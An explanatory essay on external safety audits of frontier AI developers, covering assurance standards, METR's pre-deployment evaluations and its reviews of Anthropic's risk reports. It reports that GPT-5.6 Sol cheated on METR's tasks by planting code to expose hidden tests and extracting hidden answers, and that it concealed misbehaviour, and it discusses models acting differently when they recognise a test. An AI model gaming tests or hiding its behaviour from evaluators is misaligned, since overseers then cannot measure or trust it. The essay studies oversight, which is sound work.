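# External safety audits of frontier AI developers: what the reports contain and what they are for

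## What an external audit is and who takes part

In an external safety audit, people outside an AI company examine its models or how it manages their dangers. Most audits concern frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The dangers are severe ones: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that escape their developers' control. The external assessors include nonprofits, consulting firms and government institutes, which may call this work by different names. Their reports range from a few paragraphs in a company document to a signed audit required by law.

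Some readers of these reports hope to judge a developer from outside and attach consequences to that judgement. Others mainly want developers to find and fix their own faults, or want to know whether a company followed a set of rules. Much of the argument between them starts because people use the word "audit" for at least four kinds of work.

### Evaluation, audit, compliance check, consulting

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual form, in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. An audit is an independent examination in which the auditor judges the findings against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion for people other than the party being examined. A compliance check is narrower and establishes whether a developer followed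 specified rules, in law or in its own policy. A consultant is an outside expert whom a company hires to help it improve and who answers to that company.

| | Who asks for the work | Criteria | Main readers | Closing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, a government or the assessor itself | Often only the test's own scoring | Researchers and the developer's staff | A measurement, with the conditions of the test |
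| Audit | The developer, a regulator or a customer | Stated standards that readers can see | People outside the developer | An opinion on whether the subject meets the standards |
| Compliance check | A regulator, or a developer with a duty to show compliance | Specific rules in law or company policy | The regulator or the company's board | A finding that the developer did or did not follow each rule |
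| Consulting | The developer | Whatever client and consultant agree on | The client | Advice |

A test of whether a model can help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus is, by itself, an evaluation, and it produces a score. The developer may also have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, and declared that the model is below the framework's danger threshold. An auditor would treat the score as one piece of evidence, examine how the developer obtained it and what else the developer knew, and then give an opinion on whether the declaration holds. A compliance check might only need to establish that the developer ran the test before release, as it had promised in its framework. A consultant given the same score would suggest better safeguards.

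These categories can overlap. A compliance check is also an audit if an independent party does it and states a conclusion for outsiders. Evaluations often supply the evidence for audits. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes this relationship as two layers, in which people test the system and an independent professional then weighs the results and issues an opinion that someone else can reasonably rely on.

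### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the company being examined. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three usual categories. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the examiner is the other party to a contract, typically a customer, or someone the customer hires to check that the supplier delivers what it promised. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific job of auditing, usually against existing standards. The paper's example of a third party is a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

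*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, instead classes contractors as second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for examiners with no contractual relationship to the company. Under that definition, the Myanmar assessment would be second-party rather than third-party. A model third-party audit would be something like the investigation by ProPublica journalists that found racial disparities in a score courts used to predict reoffending. Raji and colleagues value such investigations highly but say they are not conventionally considered audits.

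The disagreement led researchers to sign an open letter against pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, for advertising a "third-party audit" that the company had funded and its own employees had helped write. The problem is worse in frontier AI, because assessors need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and permission comes with an agreement. By the stricter definition, there may be almost no third-party audits of unreleased frontier models. Raji and colleagues advise examining the particular arrangement rather than relying on the label. This seems right, and it means asking who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could stop the report.

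### Roles and degrees of assurance

Accountants faced these questions long before anyone audited an AI model. They answered them in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. Assurance here means the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion gives its readers. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) reproduces the full text.

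The *responsible party* is accountable for the *underlying subject matter*, the thing being examined. Someone, often the responsible party, measures the subject matter against the *criteria* to produce a claim about it. The *practitioner* is the independent professional who gathers evidence and states a conclusion about the claim. The *intended users* are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, and they must include someone other than the responsible party. The work is an "attestation engagement" if the practitioner checks another party's measurement, and a "direct engagement" if the practitioner also does the measuring.

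In a frontier AI audit, the developer would be the responsible party, and its models and safeguards would be the subject matter. The claim might be a risk report, in which the developer argues how much risk its models pose. An audit firm would be the practitioner, and regulators, customers or the public would be the intended users. A specialist testing group is harder to place. If it tests a model and an audit firm then relies on the results, the group looks more like the measurer, or like an expert the practitioner calls in. The practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion.

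Audit criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must have access to them. Finding such criteria is the hardest part of auditing AI. Brown gives the example of a claim that a system is fair, which nobody can audit as it stands. An auditor could examine a claim that a hiring system's selection rates stay balanced between groups within a stated tolerance. Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells AI audits, thinks the profession's existing rules will carry over and that the main obstacle is the shortage of criteria for how AI systems behave. The European Union's audits of large online platforms are some evidence for this. By Brown's account, the big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure but had to devise many of their own criteria for how the algorithms should behave. AI models also give different outputs from run to run, and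 auditors have not settled how many runs make a sufficient sample.

ISAE 3000 recognises two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the practitioner accepts of reaching the wrong conclusion about a materially false claim. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. This includes evaluating the design of the relevant internal controls and doing more than asking staff to confirm that the company has put them in place. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and does less work, and may rely more on interviews and examine fewer items. The result must still increase readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

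A reasonable-assurance conclusion is stated positively. For an AI developer, it might read, "In our opinion, the risk report complies with the published framework in all material respects." A limited-assurance conclusion is a double negative, such as, "On the evidence we obtained, nothing came to our attention to make us believe that the risk report materially departs from the framework." The value of a limited-assurance conclusion depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked, so the report has to summarise the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been. A proposed scale for frontier AI has four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditors accept without verification.

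Instead of giving a clean conclusion, practitioners can accept the claim "except for" a named matter (a qualified conclusion), reject it (an adverse conclusion) or decline to give a conclusion (a disclaimer). A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, issue a disclaimer or withdraw from the engagement.

Evaluators have no equivalent obligation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, independent work often needs 20 business days or more. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. That is reasonable for an evaluation, since readers can give the result less weight. An auditor in the same position would have had to ask whether any clean conclusion was possible.

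### The participants

Developers hold the models and usually decide who gets access to them before release. Several of the best-known assessors are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio covers biology.

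Commercial firms now take part too. The consulting firm Accenture owns Faculty, an AI company that does safety testing. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership that made Accenture the field's first embedded assessor, one whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Another firm, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes.

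Governments both test models and read audit reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain both test frontier models. A government may keep its criteria private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House meant to share its framework for vetting models before release only with a select group of companies. Such vetting can inform officials, but it can hardly give the public assurance in the accountants' sense, because the public cannot see the standard.

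Regulators enforce legal duties, which in the United States now include a state requirement for independent audits. Insurers could use the reports to price the risk of covering a developer, and investors could use them to judge how much they might lose. Businesses that buy AI products also read the reports. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that these buyers need to know which safeguards an assessor examined and which it left out. Desai's firm sells such assessments.

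### From GPT-4 to the White House accord

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). It never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the tests that reliably judging the model's risky capabilities would require experiments on the final version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning.

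Politicians soon adopted the idea of outside testing, but defined it loosely. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would do security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the promises left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies made the same promise that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

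Some people had come to think of METR as an auditor, but METR later clarified that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described that work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release, and METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Measured against the accountants' scheme, the pilots lacked intended users beyond the developer and enough evidence to support a conclusion. METR said its top priority was the science of evaluation, including test protocols that auditors of any kind could use. It remained open to formal third-party work if governments required access or companies granted it.

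By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for regulation that would require transparency and third-party audits and make embedded evaluators permanent. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The Trump administration had been less supportive. Its officials distrusted many assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

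On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team make sure those controls work, and partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who also assesses whether they work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

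The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who had negotiated binding security agreements for the US government pointed out that the signatories say only that they believe companies "should" adopt the controls. They use the firmer "will" when they promise to meet regularly and work out standards.

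The accord still lacks most of the rules that would define an audit. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* observes that it has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which methods to use, what a report must contain or whether anyone publishes it. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Desai adds that it lacks rules on conflicts of interest, including when a firm examines controls it helped to design.

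The wording leaves other gaps. Assessors are to establish whether controls operate "as intended", which, without other criteria, means as the developer intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence, but they name only the board committee as a reader of the assessor's report. The external party may be an "auditor or evaluator", so a developer could meet the commitment with either a few days of tests on its safeguards or a year-long audit that ends in a signed opinion.

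## What external safety reports contain now

METR, whose early pilots fell short of audits, now publishes two main kinds of report on frontier developers. In a pre-deployment evaluation summary, it describes tests it ran on a model before release. In a review of a risk report, it judges whether the developer's evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Neither kind ends in an audit opinion, but the reviews come closer because the reviewer has a definite claim to assess. Investigations after an incident take a different form.

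### Pre-deployment evaluation summaries

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. It did the other three without the developer's involvement, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

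In June 2026, METR (2026) published its summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It opens with a note on independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The summary then lists what OpenAI provided. METR had the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire that METR was piloting.

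METR's main test was meant to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The attempt largely failed because METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model planted code in its trial submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

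METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. For comparison, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

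METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research and development (AI R&D) possible, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement may well be right, since full automation is a demanding standard, but METR's own test contributed little to it. METR relied mostly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on extrapolating the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

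METR concentrated on capabilities rather than alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), but it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about these incidents. OpenAI had also refrained from training against the chain of thought. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably also have come to light.

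Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questions that reassurance. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing it down, in which case the absence of visible scheming would be weaker evidence that the model isn't scheming. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection, and that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could rule this out. The reassurance seems fair for crude cheating of the sort OpenAI caught, but weak for anything subtler.

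The summary's footnote may be its most useful part for an outside reader. In it, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for confidential material without interfering with conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

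METR drafted the Claude Opus 5.5 summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Anthropic then published the summary in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and METR (2026) posted it on its own site in September.

METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 now would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model are relevant to the first question, but they aren't enough to answer the second, which is about the company.

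METR had access for testing over 10 business days, half the time that the evaluators' voluntary standard suggests independent work often needs. It used five tasks, including a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun (a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible) and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and states that it did not verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

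Those exclusions matter when a developer cites the result. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives its own determination that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and adds that external testing produced findings consistent with this. The wording is careful, but someone who read only the executive summary could easily conclude that an outsider had checked the determination, when METR had expressly stated that it was not doing so for any policy threshold.

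The two summaries also differ in ways that make them hard to compare. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a view on a specific threshold in the developer's framework, but it declined to for Opus 5.5. It stated how many days it had for Opus 5.5 but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and each developer settle these matters case by case, so readers have to go through the notes each time.

### Reviews of a developer's risk report

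A risk report gives reviewers more to assess, because the developer has to spell out an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, breaks its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and reject others.

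METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions hid from other readers. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was mainly concerned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

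The May 2026 review followed the same pattern, with a sharper split between the conclusion and the evidence.

### The May 2026 review: claim and evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any domain. The claim did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the reasoning. Anthropic accepted that many kinds of automated research could be dangerous, but it focused on AI R&D because it understands that field best and treats it as an early proxy for the others. It argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, then it could not automate AI R&D, and the risk from automated research in general was low for the time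 being.

Almost everything therefore depended on whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic could no longer settle that with its standard autonomy tests, because the model had reached the top of most of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

For the review, Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement. It contained an internal review of the risk report, some results of the company's monitoring for signs that AI R&D was accelerating, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents. A small METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic sent more information during the correspondence, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

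METR also drew on what it had learned during the March sabotage review. For that review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of its report and supplied five passages it had removed from the public version. The February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. It found that the summaries it could compare with the correspondence were generally consistent with it, which is useful to readers because they could not make the comparison themselves.

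METR then rated five claims on whether the report gave enough clear information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR itself agreed, using evidence from any source. The table shows the ratings from the updated review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating R&D in key domains | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
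| This is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from these models automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold across the industry if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

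The second row is the odd one because METR agreed that the risk was very low, even though it was unsure whether the first claim was enough to establish low risk. It must have had other grounds for agreeing.

### The staff survey

The central survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant flaw, since respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would choose the same answer. Even if every respondent chose it, the risk could still be higher than anyone would call very low.

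The result became unanimous only after Anthropic directly contacted five of the 16 respondents, who had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic reported that these respondents had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that staff may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

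The survey's framing may have influenced answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that tier. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated these issues and the small sample as minor.

METR was more troubled by asking staff at all. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. METR doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge such effects much better, and it especially doubted that they could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used for long.

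METR also found two gaps in the argument that no survey could have filled. First, Anthropic had not argued explicitly that AI R&D would become automatable before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field. Second, AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the research would not be fully automated by Anthropic's test, but AI could still advance fast enough to create the risks Anthropic was worried about. The second gap seems more serious because it would remain even if every survey respondent had been perfectly calibrated.

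### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It changed its mind because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any dangerous field of research.

METR could rate an issue "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It never used that rating, but without the outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and it would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it. The softer ratings therefore partly reflect events after Anthropic made its case, so METR's criticisms are a better guide than its agreement to how good the case was at the time.

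Months of uneventful public use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 in May, but this evidence was not available when deciding whether to release the model in February. METR's March review of the sabotage report also relied on public use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. There is no such evidence for a model that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models, so METR could not rely on public use in the same way when it reviewed that report.

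Based on its criticisms, METR recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let staff enter any percentage. It also recommended more respondents, more neutral wording, and a clear description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. METR suggested indicators that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance) and spending on various inputs to AI R&D.

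### Why there are two versions

METR began the official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March, and followed with a draft of the review on 14 April. When METR finished, it expected Anthropic to correct some of the problems it had found, so it delivered two reviews on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected it to read after revision. METR published both on 8 May.

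They differ in only two criticisms. Anthropic had written that none of the survey's participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it disclosed in correspondence that one of the five people it had followed up with never directly answered the question. METR proposed the more accurate statement that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The original review rates this as a significant issue with the information provided. The other criticism was minor. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, and the risk report omitted that word, which slightly overstated the result.

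METR published both the original and the updated review, as it had with the March review. It advises people to read the original, and it promised a further update if Anthropic's revisions differed in any way that changed its opinion. The original keeps the miscounted answer in the main findings, which preserves the evidence that outside scrutiny caught something. The updated version is needed because some of METR's criticisms in the original refer to sentences that would soon no longer exist.

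Anthropic requested no redactions in the May review, and METR could have disclosed any that Anthropic had requested. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR was free to tell people throughout that a review was under way, which limited that power somewhat because a veto would have been noticeable. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### From the February report to the August report

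Two METR reviews cover Anthropic's August report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the report's case on misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic held a veto but made no redactions.

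METR followed up its May review in November with *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by that date. It was now questioning a substantive judgement, whereas in May it had accepted both the risk level and the capability claim and faulted only the proof.

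Anthropic later made some of the changes METR had asked for. METR had argued that partial automation could be dangerous and that Anthropic should track the pace of progress. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI R&D in the August report. A month later, the Opus 5.5 system card compared the model with human researchers and also reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. A test based on pace can detect the scenario that worried METR, in which people still choose the direction and AI does the rest. METR's advice may not have caused these changes, since Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration before the May review.

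A test of pace is also open to dispute. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR estimated in a companion study that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Because the estimate is close to a doubling and "most" does not specify AI's exact share, careful readers of the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the test.

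The reports also still include staff opinion as evidence. In informal polls and interviews for the same study, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. These are self-reports of the kind METR distrusted in May. They also don't measure the company's overall pace, because researchers who finish their own tasks much faster may still have to wait for computing power or colleagues.

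The terms of publication moved closer to what METR wanted. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether any had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also had far more data than before. This greater access had a drawback: in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

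Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. A reviewer it commissioned would work for the trust rather than for the management whose argument was under review.

### What the reports leave out

METR's reviews are unusually open about how METR reached its conclusions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025 to find out how common such openness was. They first used 25 papers on evaluation and auditing to list what a good report should disclose, then refined the list in interviews with 10 experts. The result is the "audit card", a template for the context readers need to interpret an evaluation. Assessors can publish it separately or include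 the same information in an existing document such as a system card.

Staufer and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on each of the card's six elements, where 0 means no information, 1 minimal and 2 comprehensive.

| Element | What the report should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The assessors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal of the evaluation, and when its results will be out of date | 1.25 |
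| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What version of the system the assessors could use, with how much time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected the assessors, who paid them, and what incentives they had | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review of the methods, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

Three principles apply across all six: assessors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. Of the 20 reports, 18 gave at least some justification and 18 acknowledged limitations, but only 12 stated assumptions. Twelve covered the assessors' expertise and three covered their background. The average score over all nine items was 0.86. Scores varied widely even within one company. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, the highest score in the survey.

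The averages for access and integrity are low because most reports gave no information about either. Only seven of the 20 gave any information about access and only three gave any about integrity, and none covered either comprehensively. Many of the reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, but the outside assessors did worse on integrity. All seven reports from Apollo Research, METR or government institutes scored zero, while the three that scored above zero came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. On access, three of the seven outside reports received a minimal score.

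These numbers measure only disclosure. Staufer and colleagues did not judge how well anyone had carried out an evaluation, and a report could earn full marks for review by explaining that no review had taken place. The three-point scale is coarse and applied by hand, and 20 reports is a small sample, but a result of zero out of seven is hard to attribute to coarse scoring. As of early 2025, readers of these assessors' reports generally could not find out how the assessors had been chosen or what they stood to gain.

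By this standard, METR's 2026 documents are a clear improvement. Its notes on independence cover the non-disclosure agreement and the developer's power over the text, and in the Opus 5.5 summary METR also discloses that it worked unpaid. In the GPT-5.6 Sol summary, however, METR does not say how long it had the model, which staff did the work, how METR and OpenAI came to agree on the evaluation, or whether anyone independent reviewed the methods. The May review of the risk report is better because it has an appendix giving dates, terms and the nature of the contacts with Anthropic.

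### Reporting standards: AEF-1 and STREAM

The AI Evaluator Forum, the assessors' industry group, has turned part of this into a standard called AEF-1, under which assessors disclose who they are, what access they had and what limits the developer placed on publication. Older reports mostly left out this information. An assessor that discloses a developer's veto is still subject to it, but readers can at least discount the findings accordingly.

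STREAM is a proposed standard for how developers report evaluations in the documents that accompany a model. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It initially covers chemical and biological tests. A developer that follows STREAM explains how a test relates to a real threat, how it built and scored the test, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full ability. It also gives the model's results next to a baseline, such as the scores of human experts, and explains how the results affected its judgement of the risk. The proposal includes a three-page template.

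The Opus 5.5 system card shows why such detail matters. In the executive summary, Anthropic states that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Its stated reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. To check this, an outside biologist would need to know what the weaknesses were, how specialists performed on the same tests, and what score would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. An executive summary has no room for these details, so they have to go in the body of the report, for which STREAM is in effect a checklist.

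Both standards are voluntary, and it is hard to tell who has adopted them because an assessor or developer can follow one without naming it. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol contains much of what AEF-1 requires but does not mention it. METR had already published the same note on independence with its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report in November 2025. Neither standard requires an assessor to reach an overall conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The nonprofit AVERI has proposed a full structure for audit reports that is meant to provide one.

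## The case for reports that outsiders can rely on

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that aims to make independent audits normal for every frontier developer. Its co-founder Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser. He came away believing that companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside scrutiny (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). When AVERI launched in January 2026, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a long paper on frontier AI auditing, which argues that audits should let outsiders hold developers to account.

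AVERI does not plan to sell audits, though it wants to help run pilots. Its funders include some non-executive employees of frontier developers and an insurer that would use audits to check compliance with its own standards.

### The argument from confidential evidence

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, but it also profits from releasing them. Outsiders may not profit from a release, but most of them see only what any customer sees. Some of the evidence they lack can't safely be made public. For example, developers withhold details of how they test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, because those details could help an attacker. Developers also use some models only internally, so outsiders wouldn't come across problems with them. Brundage and co-authors therefore want an independent party to examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion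 that other people can use.

They give auditors the jobs of verifying what a developer claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification alone would be worth little if the developer made only trivial claims. For example, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company "thought about safety" before a release, but nobody would learn anything useful from that.

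The co-authors also expect audits to change incentives. At present a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without paying for the same safeguards, and customers struggle to tell them apart. With credible audits, customers could choose the safer product and insurers could charge riskier companies more. A court could use an audit to decide who was to blame for an accident, and the audit might help clear a developer that had acted responsibly.

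This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI might kill everyone. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, compares audits to the product testing that grew up around electricity, and argues that even for a normal technology "it doesn't make sense for companies to check their own homework". The idea has support well beyond AVERI. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries have backed a statement supporting independent evaluations.

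### Why the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and co-authors call this an "abstraction error", and much of their proposal is meant to avoid it.

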